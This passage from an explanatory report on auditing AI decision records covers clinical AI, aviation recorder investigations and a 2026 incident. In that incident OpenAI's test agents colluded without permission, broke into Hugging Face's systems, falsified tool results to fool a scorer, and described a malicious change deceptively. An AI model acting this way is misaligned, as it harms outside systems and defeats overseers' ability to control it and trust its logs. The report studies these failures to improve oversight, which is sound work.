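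Its speed makes perturbation tests practical. When the researchers left out two enzyme tests used to diagnose pancreatitis, accuracy on that diagnosis fell by 54 percentage points. Leaving out scans or routine blood tests made no difference. The researchers also changed the order of the options, the wording of the questions and the format of the records in 14 ways, and accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points.

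Decision2Care's confidence scores were also informative. Its diagnosis was right 98.5% of the time in the half of admissions where it was most confident. The researchers traced each of the four errors in that half to a single imaging report. These results come from past records, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as right if it matched the one the hospital had recorded.

### VERDICT: decisions from a solver

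*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's requirements into logical conditions and looks up the patient's value for each. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision.

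A constructed example shows the steps. A trial has four requirements, and the patient's record gives the following:

| Requirement | Patient's value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | 64 | Observed in the record |
| eGFR of at least 30 | 28 | Observed in the record |
| Not taking insulin | Not taking it | Filled in by a policy that unmentioned drugs count as not taken |
| Able to attend every month | Unknown | Unresolved |

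The solver finds that the requirements and the patient's values can't all hold, so the patient is ineligible. It then searches for the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision, which VERDICT calls the pivotal conditions. Here the set contains only the eGFR. VERDICT also reports that eligibility would depend on the assumption that the patient can attend every month.

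The paper's test of such reports is self-faithfulness. A decision-maker is self-faithful if changing the conditions it names as pivotal changes its decision. Researchers can measure this without anyone judging the explanation:

flip rate = cases in which the decision changes / cases in which the named conditions were changed

For a numerical condition, the new value has to cross the trial's limit. Raising the eGFR from 28 to 29 changes the value but leaves the patient ineligible.

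VERDICT's flip rate is 100% by construction, because the solver works out the decision and the pivotal conditions from the same formula. This doesn't guarantee that the formula matches the patient's record. If the language model misreads the eGFR, the solver will reach a wrong decision and report pivotal conditions that are consistent with it.

Language models that decided eligibility in text did much worse. After a model rejected a patient, researchers edited the record to remove the obstacles the model had stated, then asked it again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Explicitly asking one system in its prompt what would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

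Some of these failures may have come from flawed edits in the test. Language models made and checked the edits, and a clinician who reviewed a sample found only about 80% of them valid. If that share held throughout, the best system's rate on valid edits would be between 56% (45/80, if every invalid edit flipped the decision) and 81% (65/80, if none did). Even at the high end, the systems often gave a reason for rejection that didn't determine the outcome.

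A high flip rate shows that the named conditions can change the decision, but not that the list is complete. A medication agent that named only the eGFR could pass even if the nurse's note could also reverse its recommendation. An agent could also raise its score by naming every condition it can think of. The solver avoids this by searching for the smallest set.

VERDICT with GPT-5-mini agreed with the benchmark on 304 of 363 patient-trial pairs. Of the 59 disagreements, 31 came from how it filled in missing information and 10 from misreading the text. Because the record includes the assumptions it made, a doctor could find and override them. A clinician preferred VERDICT's explanations in 24 of 32 comparisons with two other systems, and the other systems' explanations in three. All the patient records were synthetic and tidier than real ones.

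### What recomputing the last step settles

| Design | Who writes the record | What an auditor can recompute | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLog | Software around the model | Nothing from the entry alone, though its inputs allow a rerun | How the model reached its output |
| ClinGuard | A program separate from the agent | The verdict on a proposal | Why the agent made the proposal |
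| Decision2Care | The controlling software | Each action, from the probabilities | Why the model gave those probabilities |
| VERDICT | The solver and the software around it | The eligibility decision, from the patient's values | How the model arrived at the values |

In ordinary agents, the language model both makes the decision and writes the justification, so nothing forces the two to agree. When a rule or solver makes the decision, the recorded rule determines the last step, and an auditor can repeat that step exactly. The language model's earlier answers, which that step uses, remain unexplained.

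How much this helps depends on what the designers ask the model. If they ask for a patient's latest eGFR, the auditor can compare the answer with the laboratory's result. If they ask whether the patient should stop metformin and the model answers 0.93, no source contains the right number. The nurse's note might have raised the answer from 0.4 without the record showing it. The auditor would still need a perturbation test and a calibration check.

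A hospital could therefore ask the language model only factual questions and leave the decision to the formulary rule. The note could then affect the recommendation only by making the model misread a fact. But the rule would have to cover everything that matters, including a temporary fall in kidney function and the patient's own wishes, and doctors often need to use their judgement in cases that a simple rule doesn't cover.

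### How explanations affect the people who read them

A doctor may find the justification in a decision record convincing even when the recommendation is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the December 2025 preprint unless another source is named.

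The members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and an AI model's prediction was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation.

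The written explanations were post-hoc rationalisations by design. An image classifier made the prediction, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
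| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI in both situations. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This sounds like a medical reason, and a reader without training couldn't tell that it didn't settle the diagnosis. The extra harm from written explanations was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

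Overall, people given written explanations improved the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for those given only the prediction, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table held at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would be worse than no explanation once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. An auditor who investigates complaints may well be working with a set of cases in which the agent was right less often than that, even if it is usually right.

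The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each image, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was correct. But when unaided accuracy is that low, wrong suggestions can't reduce it much, so the experiment wasn't a strong test of whether explanations can mislead doctors. The two groups also did different tasks, so it's hard to attribute the difference in their results to medical training.

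Written explanations didn't clearly help the physicians' accuracy either. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that their accuracy improved by 17.7% when they saw an explanation with the AI's prediction and by 25.8% when they saw the prediction alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

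When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. A doctor reviewing the metformin recommendation could guard against this by reading the chart and deciding what to do before opening the agent's record.

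## Aviation records: crew accounts, flight recorders and AI

Airliners already carry two recorders, whereas researchers checking doctors' notes had to bring their own. Pilots give accounts of their own work in crew reports, logbook entries and interviews. The flight data recorder and the cockpit voice recorder capture the same flight automatically, so investigators can compare the accounts with the recordings.

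The flight data recorder stores a fixed set of measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. It also registers some of the crew's actions, including each press of the radio transmit button. The voice recorder picks up sound through a microphone that usually sits above and between the pilots. Investigators can hear radio calls, conversations and warnings, and can work out engine speed from the noise, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

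Neither recorder captures thoughts. The voice recording contains a pilot's intention only if the pilot said it aloud. A pilot who sees a warning light and silently decides to ignore it can leave the same recordings as one who never noticed it.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents. It doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. Organizations with a stake in the findings still take part and contribute technical knowledge. In the first investigation described here, they included Delta Air Lines, the FAA and unions for pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

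### Northwest 188: what the recordings added

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. It had been out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. The pilots told investigators that they had been discussing a new scheduling system with their laptops open. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the flight lets readers compare their account with several independent records.

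| Crew's account | Independent record | What the comparison settles |
|---|---|---|
| The first officer called air traffic control, but neither pilot remembered on which frequency | Controllers received the call at 20:12:46 on 132.125 MHz, a Winnipeg frequency | The time and frequency of the call |
| They saw no sign of messages from the airline while their laptops were out | The airline sent eight text messages between about 19:32 and 20:11, over a link that confirms delivery to the aircraft | The aircraft received messages, but the pilots may not have seen them |
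| They heard radio chatter but not their call sign | Transcripts contain repeated calls to the flight, and flight data show no transmission for 76 minutes | Controllers called and the crew didn't reply |
| Neither pilot fell asleep, and the captain thought the scheduling conversation lasted about 15 minutes | The surviving voice recording starts on the final approach | Nothing |

Investigators used the radio frequency to help explain how the silence began. At 18:57 the first officer acknowledged an instruction to change to 132.17 MHz. Changing frequency on this aircraft requires turning a dial and then pressing a button. The pilots' next transmission, over an hour later, was on the nearby frequency of 132.125 MHz. The NTSB inferred that the first officer had probably started to turn the dial but never finished the change. A flight attendant had brought meals at about that time and the captain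 had left for the toilet, so the first officer may have been distracted. This inference is a better explanation than the crew could give from memory.

Investigators also reconstructed the flight in a simulator to find out which alerts the aircraft would have displayed. A message from the airline made a green alert flash for 30 seconds and then stay lit. Other alerts appeared as the aircraft approached and passed the last point in its programmed route, and none of them made a sound. The simulator could not show where the pilots were looking. The NTSB found that an open laptop could block a pilot's main displays, depending on its position, but the captain said his had not.

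The NTSB concluded that the pilots had failed to monitor the radio and instruments because unrelated conversation and activities distracted them. Their failure to respond is well documented, but the evidence for the reason is mainly what they said afterward. The recordings would show the same silence if both had been asleep. The pilots' accounts agree, which gives them some support, but the two had spent about an hour together in the cockpit between the event and their arrival at the gate. The captain's estimate of 15 minutes for the conversation covers only a fifth of the silence. This doesn't refute the account, because the meal would explain some of the remaining time and people absorbed in a conversation may misjudge its length.

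The controllers' interviews show a problem with asking for accounts late. Two controllers didn't remember the flight until they reviewed the voice tape, and a third had no memory of it. Once a witness has heard the tape, the witness's agreement with it is no longer independent confirmation. The same applies to an agent that receives its execution log before it explains a decision, so an auditor should ask for the explanation before providing the log.

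One manager also inferred too much from an accurate record. He saw that the computer system had transferred the flight to the next control centre and assumed that somebody had restored radio contact. The system recorded which centre was responsible for the aircraft, but controllers had no standard way to record whether they had spoken to its crew.

### Why the voice recording was no help

The aircraft's voice recorder kept only the latest 30 minutes. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that 17 of those minutes were missing. The crew shut down the engines at 21:20, but the aircraft was powered up three more times that night, and the recorder started again each time.

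The recorder had already erased the crucial conversation before the later recording began. Even if somebody had stopped the recorder at 21:20, it would have held nothing from before 20:50, which was some 37 minutes after the crew called Winnipeg. The lost 17 minutes might have included the pilots discussing what had happened, but not the event itself.

A two-hour recorder wouldn't have captured everything either. The missed frequency change was at 18:57. At 21:20, the recorder would have held only what happened from 19:20 onward, and after the 17 minutes of later recording, only from 19:37. A completeness check therefore has to compare the recording's start time with the start of the event, because an undamaged recorder can still hold nothing from the relevant period.

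### Alaska 1282: a recorder that nobody stopped

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening separated from Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. The voice recorder was undamaged and held two hours of sound. But according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about an hour and 20 minutes after the panel separated, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

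Under the airline's manual, crews were to cut power to the recorders as soon as possible after securing the aircraft. The crew didn't, and by the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded over all the audio from the flight. The flight data survived because the flight data recorder held about 68 hours, well above the required 25.

The captain and a flight attendant tried several times to speak over the cabin telephone but couldn't hear each other. Because the audio was lost, investigators couldn't determine whether anything besides the loud noise had contributed, so they didn't know whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training. In Zhao's terms, the cause was undecidable. The NTSB reported the failure to preserve the recording as a separate finding, as Zhao asks auditors to do.

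Overwriting affects near misses much more than severe crashes. A severe crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and may fly again, so the recorder keeps running. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and three of those ten were reported late.

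The same investigation found that another record was missing. During manufacture, Boeing workers opened the panel so that others could repair rivets next to it. Opening it meant removing four bolts, and Boeing's rules required a removal record listing the work and inspections needed to restore the installation, but no one created one. Someone later closed the panel without the bolts, and no worker whom investigators interviewed admitted to knowing who had opened it.

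Investigators established this from other evidence. The rivet repair required access through the opening. A photograph taken in the factory shows the panel closed but bolts missing from the visible positions. The bolt holes on the recovered panel also lacked the damage that bolts would have caused when the panel tore away.

The missing removal record hid the work and also prevented Boeing's inspection of the closed panel, which depended on that record. A hospital could create the same weakness if a pharmacist reviewed only the medication changes that an agent listed in its decision records, because an unlisted change would not be reviewed. Starting the review from the hospital's order system would prevent this.

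### How long recorders must keep sound

Regulators have responded to overwriting by requiring longer recordings. The US required two hours until a 2024 law raised that to 25 hours for many aircraft, and the FAA's 2026 rule extended the increase to others. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already required 25 hours for large new aircraft. The US dates in this table come from the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of 10 August 2026.

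| Aircraft | When a 25-hour voice recorder is compulsory |
|---|---|
| New US airliners | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new US aircraft of at least 27,000 kg, with 29 or fewer passenger seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new US aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing US airliners | By 16 May 2030 |
| European aircraft above 27,000 kg | If built after 1 January 2021 |

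The US requirements for private, charter and other non-airline aircraft apply only to those that already had to carry a voice recorder. The Alaska 1282 aircraft falls under the 2030 deadline, so recordings can continue to be lost in similar ways for several years.

Extra storage is cheap on new aircraft, where the FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing a recorder in the existing fleet costs about $25,000 before any extra installation work.

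Whether a recording survives depends more on how soon people recognise an incident than on how long the incident lasts. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco and descended to 100 feet before climbing away over waiting aircraft. The dangerous part was short, but the recorder had overwritten it before the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was. The FAA notes that investigators therefore lacked "direct evidence of the flight crew's decision making".

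Hospitals may need to keep logs for far more than 25 hours. If a medication agent wrongly stops metformin, a doctor may discover the harm only when the patient's blood sugar is high at a check-up months later. The hospital should therefore base its retention period on how long such errors take to surface. It should also preserve the relevant logs automatically when somebody reports a problem, since Alaska 1282 shows that a written instruction to save a recording may not be enough.

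In a public consultation, pilots' unions and individual pilots objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds. Some predicted that crews would speak less openly if an employer could later listen to 25 hours of conversation, which would make the recordings less informative and could make flying less safe. FAA rules forbid the agency to use voice recordings to impose fines or act against a pilot's licence, but the agency does not control what airlines do with recorders they own.

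A record is more useful for finding out how somebody works if its contents don't determine their punishment, and the same is true for AI. A developer who penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace may teach it to write less there, as the incentives in the verification game suggest.

### Explanations for the crew and for investigators

EASA is now deciding what to require of AI in aviation, including the explanations systems should provide. Its guidance for developers, the concept paper on AI, distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability concerns what users need to understand while they work. Development and post-operational explainability concerns people who examine the system before it enters service, or after something has happened, as accident investigators do.

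One explanation can't serve both pilots and investigators. In a constructed example, an AI assistant recommends diverting to a nearer airport because a headwind will leave too little fuel. The pilots need that reason in a few words, soon enough to check it against their instruments. An investigator needs the wind and fuel data the system received, its software version, the other airports it considered, and the times of the recommendation and the crew's response.

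The investigator also needs a copy of the explanation the crew saw, even if it was wrong, because the crew may have acted on it. To test whether that explanation was faithful, the investigator would have to rerun the system with a different wind.

Some AI explanations are calculated rather than written by the model. SafeOPS's *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM* (air traffic management) include an example that uses SHAP, which divides a prediction among the model's inputs by estimating how the prediction changes when each input is or isn't available. SHAP is therefore closer to a perturbation test than to a written justification. It works best with a fixed list of inputs, such as wind speed and distance from the runway.

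The European rules are unfinished. EASA's guidance began with Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2, which works with them and may make decisions under their oversight. EASA put a proposed third issue of the concept paper out for a ten-week consultation, adding the more autonomous Level 3. A separate rulemaking project, RMT.0742, is meant to turn the guidance into EASA rules and accepted ways of complying.

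EASA published the first proposal from that project in November 2025 and allowed three months for comments, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include automatic logging (Article 12).

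Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes a second proposal, which is meant to connect these specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. EASA had planned this proposal for 2026, but at the end of May the latest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* was about aerodromes. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the agency as still moving towards aviation-specific requirements. Developers therefore have guidance and a general proposal, but no finished rules on what an aviation AI must record.

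In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify everything it produces, but that it should be qualified if people rely on it without such checks. By this standard, a medication agent's quoted eGFR would need less scrutiny than its stated reason.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions, Halldale reports. But investigators couldn't trace the pilots' decisions on Northwest 188 either, which complicates this objection. Airlines have long experience of how people fail and have built training and procedures around it, which is partly why they rely on pilots anyway. They have much less experience of how language models fail,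 and this supports the association's caution even though human reasoning is also hidden.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

Flight recorders are a good model for who should write a record and when. They run on every flight, so nobody has to predict which flight will go wrong, and the crew doesn't write the record. But their independence is limited, since a pilot can cut the power and an airline can let the recorder overwrite itself. The software that logs an agent's actions needs to be protected from an operator who might switch it off or let its records be overwritten.

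Deciding what to record is easier for an aircraft than for an AI agent, because engineers can list before take-off the physical quantities that describe a flight. Anything in the chart might influence a medication agent, and no one could have listed the nurse's remark about tablets in advance. A log with fixed fields for eGFR, dose and age would omit that remark.

Everything the agent reads passes through the surrounding program as data, so the program can save the complete text, including the remark, for an auditor to read. A flight recorder can't save what a pilot saw, so an investigator of Northwest 188 had to use a simulator to learn which alerts were on the screens.

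The biggest difference from aviation is that an auditor can rerun the agent. A simulator can repeat the conditions of a flight, but the original pilots now know how it ended, and other pilots may behave differently. Tests with other people can still be informative. After Alaska 1282, investigators learned that the crew had not reset their microphones properly when they took off their oxygen masks. Three of the airline's simulator instructors hadn't known about the step either, which pointed to a gap in training rather than a lapse by the two pilots.

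An agent keeps no memory of earlier runs, but rerunning it requires the original model as well as the original data. A hospital that keeps its logs for ten years can't repeat a decision from the first year if the provider has since withdrawn the model. The hospital would have to get a contract that keeps the model available for audits, or run the perturbation tests before the provider withdraws it.

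## Investigations of AI agents that acted without authorization

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators could read the agents' full reasoning traces, which outside auditors rarely can. The case therefore shows which findings depend on the traces and which an investigator could reach without them.

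The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August.

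### Who noticed, and from which record

People at OpenAI saw signs of the problem well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop |
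| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected an attacker | It cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents the next day |

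On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned activity in OpenAI's infrastructure that wasn't part of the attack. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on another service that OpenAI's staff had found too. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail.

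The two companies therefore identified the attacker by comparing their records, without needing to read the agents' reasoning. They did so about nine days after the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's servers. It could have taken longer, because the alert that started OpenAI's search would probably never have sounded if all the agents had stopped on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The records existed, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents, who could have stopped the tests, didn't recognise the importance of the message board.

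OpenAI also claims that the system it now uses to monitor reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but its report describes no test of this claim. The events of 27 June show that staff can receive an alert, trace it to the right test and still let the test continue.

### How much of the activity the investigators saw

OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave the investigators the roughly 285 transcripts it selected, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. To estimate how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, and its results suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

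OpenAI then used a simple search for agents that had used the board to select a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. From a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that conclusion, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true untraced rate of about 5%.

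This reconciliation runs only from messages to transcripts. Both the sample and OpenAI's search started from the message board, so they can't reveal an agent that communicated only through other channels. METR found agents exchanging files through other services, but judged that these held a small minority of the communication.

Because transcripts were missing, the investigators also mistook "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of a project at first. The fuller set of transcripts showed that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

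### Logs that the agents falsified

Some agents in this incident put false results in their execution logs by interfering with the software that ran their tool calls. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would check their transcripts to see whether they had obtained the flag through the specified weakness, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts.

METR found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the falsified results METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. METR searched with a language model and later found several cases that the model had missed.

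OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This appears to conflict with the false results in the transcripts it gave to METR. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report explains the difference, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

Software captured the transcripts, but they weren't independent records in Zhao's sense because the agents could alter what the transcripts recorded. Hugging Face's records would still have exposed a falsified result about an action on its servers, unless the agents had altered those records too.

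### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Published accounts differ on the agents' motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation in its account of Hugging Face's post-mortem. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

METR's conclusion relies heavily on the reasoning traces. It had language-model analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour:

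| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of attempts in a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the dispute is mostly about which motive mattered more. The analysts judged that the main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR considers these two motives hard to tell apart and didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

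The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. METR saw no analyst lie outright, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

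Some evidence for the scorer motive doesn't depend on the traces. The messages show that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out what the flag was for any of their tasks, so they had little reason to steal it. Agents also warned each other that the scorer was strict about how they obtained their flags. These messages are the agents' own statements, but they were addressed to other agents who would act on them, and much of the work that followed was aimed at fooling the scorer.

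A perturbation test could provide stronger evidence. Investigators would rerun the original test but tell the agents that the scorer would check only the flag. If the agents then did not attack Hugging Face, a wish to fool the scorer would be a likely cause of the original attack. METR couldn't run this kind of test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers after the incident. This was a reasonable safety measure, but it removed the best way to check the motive.

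In a related OpenAI experiment, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym in some tests that used the software and instructions from the company's commercial products. This suggests that the setup strongly affects the behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

The list of tasks provides another clue that doesn't require reasoning traces. The 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents therefore probably turned to the board because they couldn't solve their tasks. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board, so part of the effect may come from the extra time that agents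 spend on tasks they can't solve.

### Findings with and without the reasoning

| Question | What actions and messages could establish | What the reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked Hugging Face? | OpenAI's agents, from matching credentials, a server name and an account | Nothing essential |
| Did the agents work together? | Yes, from their requests, assignments and shared files | Why individual agents agreed to help |
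| Did they know that the attack was out of scope? | Their instructions allowed only one specified weakness | Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task |
| Did they alert anyone? | No attempt found | Three to six agents considered it |
| Did they try to mislead people? | Some gave malicious changes harmless descriptions | Little sign of plans to deceive people |
| Why did they attack? | The messages point towards the scorer | Motive labels for 100 agents, which nobody checked in detail |

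The reasoning traces were most valuable for judging whether the agents understood the limits of their authorization. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A log of its actions alone would look the same if it had misunderstood its instructions. This matters for preventing another attack because clearer instructions might help an agent that misunderstood, but not one that understood and carried on.

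The agents also made little effort to falsify their reasoning, even while they falsified tool results. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have expected the scorer to ignore the reasoning. This makes their reasoning more credible than a statement written for an auditor. The search found no plans to deceive people, but this is weaker evidence, partly because the search might have missed such plans.

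Neither report compares what the agents claimed in their final submissions with what they had done, which would be especially useful to auditors. METR didn't closely examine how agents cheated when they submitted, and many of the most important agents stopped suddenly on 12 July for reasons it couldn't determine. The incident therefore doesn't show whether an agent's final report would have disclosed the attack.

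### The Australian Medicare portal

The delay was much longer in a second case. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The two detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack don't help explain this case. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the portal, and its timeline has no entries between 17 and 26 June. METR's investigation covered events from 26 June onwards. These omissions may only reflect the reports' scope, but they leave it unclear which record revealed the access, whether anybody asked the agents for an account of it, and whether anybody checked that account.

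An investigator who cannot see the agents' reasoning could still start from the portal's access log. A detailed enough log would show which pages the agents requested and what the portal returned, regardless of what the agents reported. It could also show whether they changed anything. But the government could check the log only if the portal had kept it. A system that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost the entries for 18 June more than three weeks before OpenAI's report arrived.

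### Who chose the cases and the evidence

OpenAI influenced much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack. It set the dates that METR could investigate, limited the report to 30 quotations from the reasoning traces, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR states that the report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text.

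A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the same access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in aviation. The restrictions matter most for establishing who noticed what, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside METR's scope and the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

Both cases are also known only because someone discovered them. Hugging Face detected the attack, kept records of it and published its findings. An agent that entered a system with poor logs might never appear in any report, so these two cases can't show how often agents act without authorization or how often records are good enough to trace them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across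 the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the companies' investigations. These logs could also include incidents that no victim would report because they harmed nobody outside the company.
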